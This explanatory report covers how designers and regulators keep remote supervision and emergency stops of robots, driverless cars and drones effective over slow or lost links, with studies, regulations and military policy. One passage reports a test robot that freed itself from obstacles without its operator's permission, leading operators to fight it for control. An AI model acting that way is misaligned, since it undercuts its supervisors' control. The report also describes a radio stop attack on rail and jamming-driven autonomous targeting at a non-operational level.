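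The stop's simplicity also limited the harm. A Polish security specialist explains in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that it could only brake trains within a few kilometers and had no connection to the signals or the switches that set a train's route. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim to Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) reports that there was no major safety risk. But this separation also kept staff monitoring the railway's computer networks from detecting the false commands.

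A robot's stop receiver should be able to stop the robot and do nothing else. If it is also connected to the main computer for updates or diagnostics, an attacker may be able to use it to take over the robot. The receiver should accept only commands that carry a valid code made with that robot's own secret key, so that one stolen key can't stop the entire fleet. The code should also change with every command, or an attacker could record a valid command and replay it later.

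These protections can also block a genuine stop command. A firefighter standing beside a runaway robot won't have its secret key, and a receiver with an expired key may reject its own operator's command. A physical stop button on the robot avoids both problems. Passersby may press it as a prank, but they can stop only one robot at a time.

### Cost

The independent link can be a slow, inexpensive radio that carries only stop commands and a short position report every second, so a company doesn't have to duplicate its whole control feed. An operator who sees only a moving dot on a map can still stop a robot that has left its route, but won't know to stop one that is about to hit a child on the sidewalk.

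Keeping the second path separate may cost more than buying the equipment, because the company has to test the path, replace its batteries, manage its keys and make sure that no later change connects it to the main system. Merging the two paths will often look like an easy way to save money, because the loss of independence has no visible effect until both fail together.

A vehicle's backup also needs to work only long enough to reach a safe stop, which usually takes a car much less time than its whole trip. Törngren and colleagues therefore let designers trade cost against how often the car abandons a trip, as long as any failure of the backup also makes the car stop safely. Without that rule, the car could drive for weeks with no working backup, and nobody would notice until the main system failed.

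### Machines that can't simply stop

Cutting the power would make Mohan and colleagues' pendulum fall over, so their backup has to keep balancing it. Cutting the power is also unsafe for a walking robot or, as Törngren and colleagues note, a car in a fast lane or a tunnel. For such machines, the independent link has to trigger a safe maneuver instead.

Pulling over makes a car's backup system more complex, because it has to steer, brake and detect whatever is beside the road. If the backup uses the main system's cameras and object detection, it may miss the same person or barrier that the main system missed. If it has its own, they need testing too, and the backup gradually loses the simplicity that made it trustworthy. One compromise is to give it only a few maneuvers, such as braking in the lane or moving slowly to the right, and a basic distance sensor that can block any movement toward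 an obstacle.

The right command may depend on what is below the aircraft. Over an empty desert test range, it is acceptable to end a flight by diving the aircraft into the ground. Over a city, the same command could kill people, so the independent link should instead switch the aircraft to a backup flight controller that can take it to a safe landing site. If no such site is within reach, the supervisor can only choose where the aircraft comes down, and the backup must be able to steer it there.

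## Which designs keep intervention possible over a poor link?

A supervisor can still intervene over a poor link if supervision requires less from the link, or if the robot does less as the link gets worse. Some designs send a summary instead of video, or let the supervisor choose a route instead of steering. Others set deadlines for robots to report, or restrict what a robot may do as its last instructions get older. Each design helps with only some of the steps from sensing a hazard to obeying a command, so most robots need several.

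| Design | What it economizes | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and maps in place of video | Downlink capacity | Getting data to the supervisor |
| Goals, routes and choices in place of steering | Commands | Getting a command to the robot in time |
| Predictive displays and virtual fixtures | Waiting for feedback | Understanding the scene and choosing a movement |
| Scheduled contact | Time within radio range | Getting data to the supervisor by a deadline |
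| Autonomy and permissions that depend on the link | Reliance on the human | Limiting the harm when another step fails |

### Summaries of a swarm

In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues tested how much a person needs to see of a swarm of 30 simulated robots. The 25 participants had to find six colored targets and work out which region each was in. They could tell the swarm to stop or to head toward a point. The robots then compared headings with neighbors up to four meters away until they agreed on a direction. Each participant did a ten-minute trial at each of three bandwidth levels, in random order.

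| Bandwidth | What the screen showed |
|---|---|
| Low | Reports from one robot at a time, with the last 21 kept on screen |
| Medium | The swarm's average position, an ellipse for its spread, the variation in headings, and up to four robots' own reports every half second |
| High | The position and heading of all 30 robots every half second |

The swarm stayed about as well connected at medium bandwidth as at high, although the medium-bandwidth display showed at most four individual reports for every 30 on the high-bandwidth one. At low bandwidth the swarm was less connected and people sent fewer commands, probably because they had to wait for several reports to tell what the robots were doing. Some participants had found that frequent commands to nearby points kept the swarm together, even though the instructions discouraged frequent commands. A slow display makes this kind of adjustment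 harder.

The published results cover connectivity and the number of commands, but not how many targets people matched to the right region. They therefore give more support for using summaries to steer a swarm than for using them to search with one. The robots also needed a good network among themselves to calculate the averages, so the summary used less capacity on the link to the human but more within the swarm.

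An average can hide the one robot that is in trouble. Suppose 30 robots have a spread (standard deviation) of three meters along one direction, and one of them wanders ten meters from the center, toward a road. The spread rises to only about 3.5 meters, which an operator could easily take for normal variation. If the swarm splits around a building, its average position may be inside the building, where there are no robots. The medium display reduced this problem by letting breakaway groups report separately, but that works only while they can reach the operator. A safer summary would also include the most extreme values, such as the position of the robot nearest the road.

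### A map in place of video

In *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) tested whether people could drive a robot without video. At a science center in St. Louis, 64 visitors, mostly high school students, each had three minutes to explore a maze of artificial rocks, trees and dividers. They sat several floors above the robot and couldn't see it. Everyone had a flat map that grew as the robot explored. Half also had live video, and the other half had a three-dimensional version of the map instead of video.

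| Average per participant | Video | Three-dimensional map |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 3,000,000 bits/s for the video alone | 64,000 bits/s for the whole interface |
| Joystick messages (a measure of workload) | 1,229 | 1,058 |
| Attempts to drive in a blocked direction | 14.3 | 11.0 |
| Feeling of control, from 1 to 10 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The two groups explored about the same area, but the map group made 23% fewer navigation errors with about one-fiftieth of the data. The video travelled mostly over the building's wired network and its quality was good, so a poor picture alone doesn't explain the difference. Bruemmer and colleagues suggest that video can mislead people at a doorway. The door frame leaves the camera's view before the robot has passed through, so the operator thinks the robot is already in the next room and can't understand why it won't move.

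The error count measures how often people disagreed with the robot about where it could go, because in both groups the robot prevented collisions by itself and the joystick vibrated when someone kept pushing in a blocked direction. The map showed the data the robot was using, so it isn't surprising that people with the map disagreed less often. If the robot's laser had missed an obstacle, the map would have missed it too, and the operator would have had no reason to object.

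The laser scanned one horizontal plane, and the software stretched the resulting outline upward to make walls. A map like this can omit a hole in the floor, a low curb or a tabletop at the height of the robot's camera. It can also show a child and a post as the same small block, although the child might run into the robot's path. The maze contained no moving hazards, so the experiment didn't measure how many of them such a map would miss.

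Occasional pictures would help with some of these hazards. The interface let operators place still images from the camera over the matching part of the map. A 10-kilobyte picture every ten seconds would add 8,000 bits per second, an eighth of the interface's data rate. That is frequent enough to show a hole before a slow robot reaches it, but not to show a child who runs out between two pictures.

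### Goals, routes and choices

Steering takes many commands, and each must arrive promptly. The participants with video sent almost seven joystick messages per second. A route of ten eight-byte points takes 80 bytes and can arrive a second late without harm if the robot waits for it. A choice between two options needs only one bit. Bruemmer and colleagues' robot had a shared mode in which it found its own way and could present this kind of choice in a message such as "Path blocked! Continue left or right?"

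They compared this mode with one in which the human steered and the robot only prevented collisions. In a one-minute search by 107 visitors to an exposition, people found an average of 2.9 of five objects when the robot drove and 2.4 when they steered. In a longer test, 20 teams of six had to find three mannequins. The teams whose robot drove itself took 467 seconds on average, compared with 641 for the others, and made a third fewer navigation errors. The robots had a working link throughout, so these gains came from the robot's driving and not from tolerating delay. Better speed and searching also don't show that people would catch more hazards.

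*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) applies the same approach to road vehicles. A remote assistant guides a stopped car by setting waypoints, and one version of the interface removes part of the display while the car drives itself. People tested it by clicking through an online prototype, which can show ease of use but not whether anyone would notice a hazard in time.

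Choosing among options fails when the right one isn't on the list. If a robot offers left or right but has stopped at the edge of a collapsed floor, the correct choice is to go back, so the operator needs a way to reject every option. The scene along a route can also change before the robot gets there, and the robot has to handle such changes by itself. This design therefore suits robots that can detect most obstacles but need help deciding what to do about them.

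### Movement that a supervisor can predict

When a robot chooses its own path, a supervisor has to judge from its movement whether it has noticed an obstacle. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, with 12 participants supervising simulated robots that detected an obstacle 80% of the time. The participants had to remove the obstacles the robots missed. They often intervened needlessly because a robot that had detected the obstacle turned later than they expected.

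McPherson and colleagues first recorded when each person would step in, then made the robots turn before that point. The average number of needless interventions fell from 12.5 per trial to 7.3. Treating each obstacle as twice its real size instead reduced the average to 4.7, but the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. A wider margin may therefore work as well as learning each supervisor's habits.

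This needs no extra data, because the supervisor can tell from the robot's ordinary movement that it has detected the obstacle. But the experiment did not use a limited link. With a half-second delay, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second is already 0.75 meters closer to the obstacle when the supervisor sees it pass its usual turning point. The margin must therefore allow for the delay as well as the supervisor's expectations.

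### Predictive displays

A predictive display makes up for delay by showing the operator an estimate of the robot's current state. The simplest kind, like Verplank's display for submersibles, draws the vehicle's predicted position over the last picture received. More elaborate versions let the operator work in a computer model that responds at once, while the real arm carries out the same movements after the delay. *An Operator Interface for Teleprogramming Employing Synthetic Fixtures* describes a more advanced system that translates the operator's actions in a virtual copy of the scene into program instructions for the distant robot.

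These displays are only as good as their model of the scene. Rosenberg (1993), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance*, concluded that this restricted them to simple tasks in orderly surroundings whose layout people knew in advance. Software can predict the robot's own motion well because the commands and the machine are known, but it can only estimate what other people will do.

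Video models might avoid the need for a hand-built scene by generating the missing frames directly. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly available models on simulated driving. Each received either the last nine frames or only the latest one, and generated the next eight, about half a second of video. No model combined low error, stable predictions and real-time speed, and larger models weren't consistently better. At low resolution, one model drifted toward a generic scene.

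Khalil and Kwon hadn't trained the models for this task, and specially trained ones may do better. The test also involved no human operators, so it doesn't show how prediction errors would affect their driving. But even a much better model couldn't show a child who stepped out from behind a truck after the last real picture. It might show a clear road, which is more dangerous than an obviously frozen image. A display should therefore mark which parts are predicted, and a supervisor should never confirm that a road is clear from a predicted picture alone.

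### Virtual fixtures

A virtual fixture is a guide or barrier that exists only in the control software. Rosenberg compares it to a ruler, which lets a person draw a straight line faster and with less attention. In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, Abbott, Marayong and Okamura distinguish guidance fixtures, which help keep a robot on a desired path, from forbidden-region fixtures, which help keep it out of certain areas.

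In Rosenberg's experiment, six people used a distant robot arm to put pegs into holes. They controlled it with a mechanical frame worn on the arm, which also let them feel forces. Without fixtures, a delay of 250 milliseconds reduced their performance by 36%, and a delay of 450 milliseconds by 44%. With the most effective fixtures, simulated surfaces that the operator could feel, the delay caused no measurable loss. The computer at the operator's end generated the forces from these surfaces, so they didn't have to cross the link.

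Rosenberg argues that fixtures suit changing surroundings because they don't need a detailed model of the workspace. They need less information about the scene than a full predictive display, but someone still has to position them correctly, and they stay accurate only while the objects they refer to stay in place. If the board with the holes moved two centimeters after the guide was positioned, the guide would lead the peg two centimeters to the side of the hole. The operator might also trust the guide more than a delayed picture that showed the error.

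A barrier that only resists the operator's hand limits the operator's commands but not how the robot carries them out. A delivery robot that must stay out of the road should itself check every movement against the barrier. It would then also reject a bad steering command that arrived late, provided its position estimate was accurate.

### Scheduled contact

In a cave or a damaged building, robots may have no link to the supervisor unless they come back. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets the supervisor limit how old the robots' information may become before it arrives. If the limit is 120 seconds, anything a robot maps has to reach the supervisor within that time, although the robots can communicate only at close range.

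The robots form a ring, and each normally arranges meetings only with its two neighbors. The process works as follows:

1. Two robots meet, combine their maps and exchange what they have learned about the others.
2. They choose a time and place for their next meeting.
3. They calculate whether a robot could go straight from that meeting to the supervisor before any of the supervisor's information exceeded the limit.
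4. If not, at least one of them reports to the supervisor before the meeting.
5. They explore as much new ground as they can on the way.

The test in the third step is

**time of next meeting + travel time to supervisor ≤ time of supervisor's oldest information + limit**

"Oldest information" means the latest news of whichever robot the supervisor has gone longest without hearing about. If that news dates from second 40 and the limit is 120 seconds, a new report has to arrive by second 160. A meeting at second 130 can therefore be at most 30 seconds from the supervisor.

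The limit also restricts how far the robots can explore. If *N* robots have a top speed *v* and a radio range *r*, the explored area can extend no farther from a stationary supervisor than

**(1 − 1/2ᴺ) × limit × v + N × r**

At 0.5 meters per second, with a 3.5-meter radio range and a 120-second limit, one robot could reach at most about 34 meters, since it has to go out and back. Six robots relaying messages could reach at most about 80 meters. Adding robots beyond that helps mainly by extending the total radio range.

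| Test | Robots | Limit | Oldest information reached | Area mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated office | 6 | 120 s | 118 s | 53% |
| Simulated office | 6 | 240 s | 227 s | 100% |
| Real office | 4 | 120 s | 102 s | 100% |

With the shorter limit in the simulated office, the robots spent most of their time traveling and meeting instead of exploring. The supervisor can avoid this problem by moving into the explored area. In simulations of the same office with four robots and a 150-second limit, a stationary supervisor received a map of about 70% of the office, and one who moved received a complete map. Robots that worked separately and each reported back made 16 trips and mapped 64%, while the system needed fewer than six trips whether or not the supervisor moved.

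The real-world test took place in a 25-by-20-meter office with one supervisor, an expert in robotics. Tian and colleagues prove that the schedule keeps to the limit, but a real robot may arrive late or break down. In one simulation, a robot waited 20 seconds at the meeting place before treating its missing neighbor as failed, and such waits can make the supervisor's information slightly older than the limit. The schedule still helps the supervisor, because a missed deadline is a sign that something has gone wrong.

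The guarantee covers only news sent to the supervisor, not commands sent back to the robots. In another simulation, the supervisor asked three robots to explore a particular region first. The first robot received the request at second 134 and the last at second 207. That was fast enough to change a search plan but far too slow to stop a robot from driving into a hole.

### Autonomy that follows the quality of the link

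Under dynamic allocation of control, the robot and supervisor exchange tasks as link conditions change. A fixed division of work would underuse a good link or fail on a bad one. A robot might accept steering commands while the delay is below 100 milliseconds, accept only routes when it is longer, and carry out its fallback action when contact is lost. It should stop accepting steering commands as soon as the link deteriorates, but accept them again only after the link has been good for several seconds. Otherwise, it may keep switching between modes.

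Northwestern University's *Dynamic Allocation of Autonomy* describes a framework of this kind for limited bandwidth. In a pilot study, the researchers degraded the connection in different ways, and their system predicted when degradation was occurring and which type it was. They also measured which features of a task made it hard, as a possible trigger for giving the robot more control, and found that rotations contributed more to the difficulty than straight-line movements.

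Allocating control between a human and a robot is difficult partly because the robot has to infer what the human wants. In one study, this inference was less accurate over more limited channels. The robot therefore has more trouble choosing the right moment to take over when the link is poor, which is when it most needs to choose well.

People can also lose track of who is in control. In an early test, Bruemmer and colleagues' robot began freeing itself from obstacles without the operator's permission, and some operators fought it for control. The designers then made it request permission first. Over a slow link, such a conflict could last longer because neither side would immediately receive information about what the other had done.

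A robot that needs a human to steer it past roadworks still can't be trusted to drive through them alone when the video freezes. Giving the robot more control when the link gets worse is safe only if its task becomes easier at the same time, for example because it drives more slowly or stays on one side of the road.

### Permission that expires

A robot's permission to act can also expire after a set time unless the supervisor renews it. Similarly, computer networks lend a device an address for a fixed period. As with a heartbeat, the robot slows down when no signal arrives, but each renewal requires a person to judge a particular picture.

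No published experiment appears to have tested such a scheme with human supervisors. The closest evidence comes from Bruemmer and colleagues, whose robots limited their own speed, whatever the operator commanded, so that they could stop about five centimeters from any obstacle they detected. In the following invented example, the speed limit also depends on the age of the last human confirmation.

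A warehouse robot carries pallets along an aisle with shelves on both sides, so people can approach it from ahead only by entering at the far end. It sends a picture, and the supervisor confirms that the next 20 meters are clear. The confirmation includes the picture's time stamp, which the robot compares with its own clock to determine how long ago it took the picture. Counting from the confirmation's arrival instead would make a delayed answer look fresh.

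A person could enter the aisle right after the picture and walk toward the robot at 1.5 meters per second. To be sure of stopping before they meet, the robot has to satisfy

**distance driven since the picture + braking distance + distance the person could walk by the time the robot stops ≤ 20 meters**

If each confirmation arrives two seconds after the robot takes the picture, and the supervisor sends one every three seconds, the latest confirmed picture can be up to five seconds old. At 2 meters per second, the robot drives 10 meters in that time. Braking at 2 meters per second squared takes another second and 1 more meter. The person could have walked 9 meters in those six seconds, for a total of exactly 20 meters. If the next confirmation doesn't arrive on time, the robot has to start braking immediately.

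| Greatest age of the picture before renewal | Highest safe steady speed |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4.4 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 2.0 m/s |
| 7 seconds | 1.2 m/s |
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m/s |
| 13.3 seconds | Stopped |

Letting go of a pallet on a high shelf needs a stricter rule, because the robot can't undo it if the shelf gives way or someone has walked underneath. The robot might let go only if the supervisor has confirmed that action from a picture less than three seconds old. If the action takes several seconds, the robot must check the picture's age at the last moment it can still abort.

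| Age of the latest confirmed picture | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | Let go of the pallet, if the supervisor has confirmed it; drive |
| 3 seconds or more | Drive within the speed limit; keep hold of the pallet |
| Too old to satisfy the distance rule | Stand still and keep hold of the pallet |

As the link slows, the robot loses its permissions in the right order. If confirmations take four seconds to arrive instead of two, it is still allowed to drive at 1.2 meters per second but not to release a pallet on a high shelf. If confirmations stop, it halts and keeps hold of the pallet.

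The scheme requires one confirmation every three seconds, or 1,200 per hour, which would probably cause approval fatigue. A longer clear view and a lower speed would reduce the number. If the supervisor can confirm 60 meters and the robot drives at 1 meter per second, a picture can be almost 24 seconds old before the robot has to brake.

The calculation also depends on the fastest hazard its designers considered. A forklift entering the aisle at 4 meters per second could cover 24 meters in the six seconds allowed for the person, so the robot might not stop in time. In a street, hazards can also come from the side. A van reversing at 2 meters per second from three meters away would reach the robot's path in 1.5 seconds, so a confirmation that takes two seconds would arrive too late. The robot would have to detect the van and stop by itself.

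## What may a machine do when no human can reach it?

A civilian machine that loses contact with its supervisor generally has to make itself safe, usually by stopping. The rules differ in how much human contact they require before that point. A new European law bars some mobile machines from operating unless a supervisor can watch and stop them remotely, while German and Chinese rules for driverless cars focus on what the car does on its own. Weapons are the main exception, because US policy allows some to select and attack targets while out of contact with any human.

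### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* sets safety requirements for machinery sold or put into service in the EU. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from January 20, 2027. It covers warehouse robots and probably most slow delivery robots. It doesn't cover weapons, machinery built specially for the military or police, aircraft, or vehicles that fall under the EU's separate approval rules for cars and trucks. It does cover a crane mounted on such a truck.

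The regulation sets new requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which can keep its working area safe without an operator's constant involvement. A supervisor oversees such a machine through a "supervisory function". *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, explains that the machine must send information and alerts to the supervisor, who can stop and restart it.

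Under Annex III of the regulation, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices must be working. The machine must also carry out its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so a mistaken restart command shouldn't override a sensor that has detected a person.

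The machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. Under this unusually strict rule, a farm robot that lost its link would have to stop even in an empty field where it could safely finish its work. But the requirement applies only "where relevant", which leaves room for argument about which machines need a supervisory function.

It is also unclear what "active" means. The regulation describes the supervision as non-permanent, so nobody has to watch the screen constantly. The supervisory function might therefore count as active while a server sends a heartbeat signal and the supervisor is away, unless the manufacturer also requires the supervisor to answer a prompt every few minutes.

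The regulation also changes the rule for wireless control. The 2006 directive required a machine to stop automatically whenever it didn't receive correct control signals. The new text requires that a failed or faulty connection not lead to a hazardous situation. This suits machines that are dangerous to stop abruptly, such as one carrying a load that could swing or fall. It also gives the manufacturer more to prove, because testing that a machine stops is easier than showing that no hazardous situation can arise.

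Remote-controlled mobile machines must still stop automatically if they receive no validation signal "within a specified time". This is in effect a heartbeat with a timeout. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the timeout, which affects how far the machine travels before it reacts.

The regulation requires the supervisor to have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and position, but it sets no figure for latency, bandwidth, picture quality or the share of time the link must work. A frozen picture clearly fails this test, but an inspector and a manufacturer could disagree about one that is half a second old. Such figures fit naturally in harmonized standards, the technical documents that manufacturers can follow to show compliance with EU law. These standards can set different limits for a slow warehouse cart and a fast harvester.

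### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These are systems that the Act treats as a serious danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

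Article 14 does not distinguish between someone standing beside a machine and someone on another continent. Like the machinery regulation, it sets no maximum delay for the stop command and no minimum quality for the picture, but the word "effectively" may imply a limit that depends on the danger. If a machine can injure someone within two seconds and the stop command takes four to arrive, it is hard to call the oversight effective. A manufacturer could be expected to add up the delays from sensor to brakes and compare the total with the time available.

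A manufacturer also cannot rely on the stop button alone. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A robot that kept moving because its stop command had been lost would probably fall short of both articles.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive fields listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Even then, the Act won't apply to purely military systems, and its detailed requirements won't apply directly to cars, which have separate approval rules. Whether it covers other robots will depend on how EU law classifies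 each product and its AI.

### Driverless cars in Germany

A German law of July 2021 deals with lost contact more directly than either EU act. It requires every driverless car to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car and approve maneuvers it proposes. For example, a car blocked by a fallen branch could propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor would decide whether to allow it. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously.

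The car must maintain a sufficiently stable and protected radio link to the supervisor. If the link breaks or someone gains unauthorized access to it, the car must put itself into a minimal risk condition without help. German law defines this as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This is stricter than SAE International's "stable, stopped condition", because it rules out a stop in the middle lane if the car could have reached the shoulder.

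The law gives no figure for "sufficiently stable" and doesn't define how long a gap must last before the link counts as broken. With the gaps in the earlier invented example, a car could stop 60 times a day or only once, depending on the timeout the company chooses.

Once the car has stopped, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take any steps needed for traffic safety. If the car stopped because it lost its link, the supervisor may be unable to reach them. The company would then need a separate voice connection, ideally one that doesn't depend on the same network and servers.

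A dedicated German regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 1, 2025, initially for five years. The person at the control station counts as the driver. If the connection fails, the vehicle has no driver until the connection recovers, so it needs enough automation to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even if a human does all the normal driving.

### California's new rules

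The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the state's revised rules on April 28, 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. The new rules allow driverless trucks weighing more than 10,001 pounds.

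California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a link that let a remote operator learn the car's location and status and talk to its passengers. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the 2026 rules add licensing and training standards for both remote drivers and remote assistants. An assistant who only gives advice can still cause a crash. A Waymo car, for example, passed a school bus because an agent gave it incorrect information, though no crash resulted.

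The state is also moving away from assuming that someone is always watching. Its older definition of an autonomous test vehicle included a test driver or remote operator who continuously supervised the driving. In a January 2026 draft of the new rules, the California DMV (2026) described a vehicle that can operate within its approved conditions without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Under SAE's definitions, a Level 4 car needs no human to take over within those conditions and must be able to reach a minimal risk condition alone. But neither that definition nor the 2018 link requirement specifies how long a car may keep driving after losing contact.

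California sets time limits for emergencies. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that the new rules include a 30-second limit for answering first responders' calls and let local officials close an area to driverless cars. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates these emergency provisions to July 1, 2026. The state law behind them gives a company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the closed area.

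Both limits measure the company's response, not the car's. An order to leave an area reaches only cars that are in contact, and a fire or earthquake that makes officials close a neighborhood could also damage its radio masts. Cars out of contact would have to recognize the emergency themselves, for instance from sirens, smoke or police barriers.

The new reporting rules may be just as useful. According to Transport Topics, companies must report system failures and immobilized vehicles, and the DMV can limit how many cars a company runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. After the San Francisco blackout, city officials couldn't find out how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic. With regular reports, the DMV could compare companies and cap a fleet that had become too large for its remote staff to handle.

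### China's mandatory standard

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), it covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 4 and at Level 3, where a person in the car must be ready to take over. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard also defines when and how a car must perform a minimal risk maneuver.

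The clause on lost contact is known mainly from the draft the ministry completed in June. According to 凤凰网, the draft required the car's own systems to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication was unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance, but Internet Info Agency's summary of it doesn't mention lost contact. The exact wording matters because a "reasonable control strategy" could mean driving on to a safe place or just stopping.

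An earlier draft for Level 3 cars suggests that a car may keep driving when the person in the driver's seat doesn't respond, for example because they are asleep or ill. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the car would have to carry out a "minimal risk strategy", which could move it to a place where it didn't hinder traffic. That would be much better than what happened under a strategy of the same name in Wuhan, where robotaxis reportedly stopped in the middle lanes of fast roads.

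The word "unstable" is also useful, if the final standard keeps it, because rising delay or lost packets could then count as a trigger. The car could start looking for a parking place while an operator can still help. A car that acts only once the link has failed completely may already be on a bridge or in a tunnel.

Some Chinese cities also regulate the people who support automated vehicles. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes rules that Shanghai published on November 3, 2026 for testing and demonstrating these vehicles. If a driverless vehicle becomes immobilized, it must make a minimal risk response, and the company must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each vehicle normally needs its own remote safety officer, but the authorities can allow one officer to supervise up to three vehicles.

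In the earlier example, where 1,000 cars all send a request within the same minute, one officer for every three cars would mean 334 officers instead of 70 agents. If each request took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about a minute instead of about seven. But a large staff can't help if the servers between them and the cars have failed. The 15-minute rule would then protect better, provided the company has enough crews for a mass failure and the crews can get through the traffic.

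China is trying to improve the network too. Internet Info Agency's *Two 5G Industry Standards for High-Level Autonomous Driving Approved* (2026) describes one standard for the performance of 5G networks that serve automated vehicles and another for building and testing those networks. Both took effect on September 1, 2026. Such standards can make lost links less common, but each car still needs a fallback in case a mast loses power.

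### How jamming pushes designers toward onboard target selection

Civilian designers mostly worry about accidental failures of the link. In war, the enemy tries to break it on purpose, and an attack drone that stops or returns home has failed its mission.

Jamming means transmitting noise on the frequency that a receiver is listening to. In the open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone's operator is five kilometers away and a jammer with the same power stands beside the target. When the drone is one kilometer from the target, the jammer's signal reaches it 25 times as strongly as the operator's. At 100 meters, the factor is

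**(5,000 / 100)² = 2,500**

Receivers can filter out some of this noise. But the drone also has to descend to hit its target, and hills or buildings may then block the operator's signal. The link is therefore likely to be worst in the last seconds, when the operator most needs to see the target and correct the drone's course.

The war in Ukraine has made losing contact with a machine an everyday problem. Watling and Reynolds, of the British defense institute RUSI, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. The share varied with the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was only one cause. Bondar (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said autonomous navigation could raise the success rate from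 10–20% to 70–80%. These are estimates from wartime use, not results from a controlled trial, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to move control onto the drone.

Designers have several ways to respond, and they leave different decisions to the human.

| Response to jamming | What the human decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
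| Switch to another frequency | Everything up to the impact | The enemy can jam more frequencies |
| Unroll a fiber-optic cable behind the drone | Everything up to the impact | The cable limits range and can snag or break |
| Lock onto a target that the operator has marked | Which target to attack | The operator needs a usable picture first |
| Let the drone find its own target | Where, when and what type of target to attack | Nobody checks the particular target |

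Locking on helps only if the human sees the target before the link fails. Suppose an operator can recognize a truck from 500 meters and jamming cuts the link at 300 meters. If the drone flies at 20 meters per second, the operator has ten seconds to mark the truck, and software then follows it for the remaining 15 seconds. If a stronger jammer cuts the link at one kilometer, the operator never sees the truck clearly enough to mark it. The designer must then restore the link or let software choose the target.

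Jamming gives armies a strong incentive to let drones select their own targets, but it doesn't force them to. Both sides in Ukraine have used large numbers of fiber-optic drones, which are unaffected by ordinary jamming and give the pilot a clear picture until they hit. An army that wants to keep a human in control can use these drones if it accepts their shorter range.

### What US Directive 3000.09 allows

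The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, distinguishes two kinds of weapon that may behave identically until they lose contact with their operators. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention.

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, if communications degrade or fail, they don't select and attack targets that an authorized human hasn't already selected. A drone following a truck that an operator had marked could keep following it after the link failed, but if it lost sight of that truck, it couldn't pick another. An operator can also select a "specific target group" in advance, so the approval may cover several vehicles.

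The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes this as the first major update since 2012, but an official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called it "a clarification, not a major change". The revision kept the substance of the 2012 rule on degraded or lost communications, but its other changes affect how much human contact a weapon needs.

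| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses contact | It may attack only targets already selected | Same in substance |
| Limits on each engagement | A timeframe that fits the commander's intentions | A timeframe, an area and other conditions |
| Supervised defenses exempt from senior review | Those protecting manned bases and vehicles | Also those protecting unmanned vehicles, if they attack only equipment |
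| The person in charge | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |

Human Rights Watch (2023) points out the change in the last row. It makes little practical difference, because the definition still requires a person.

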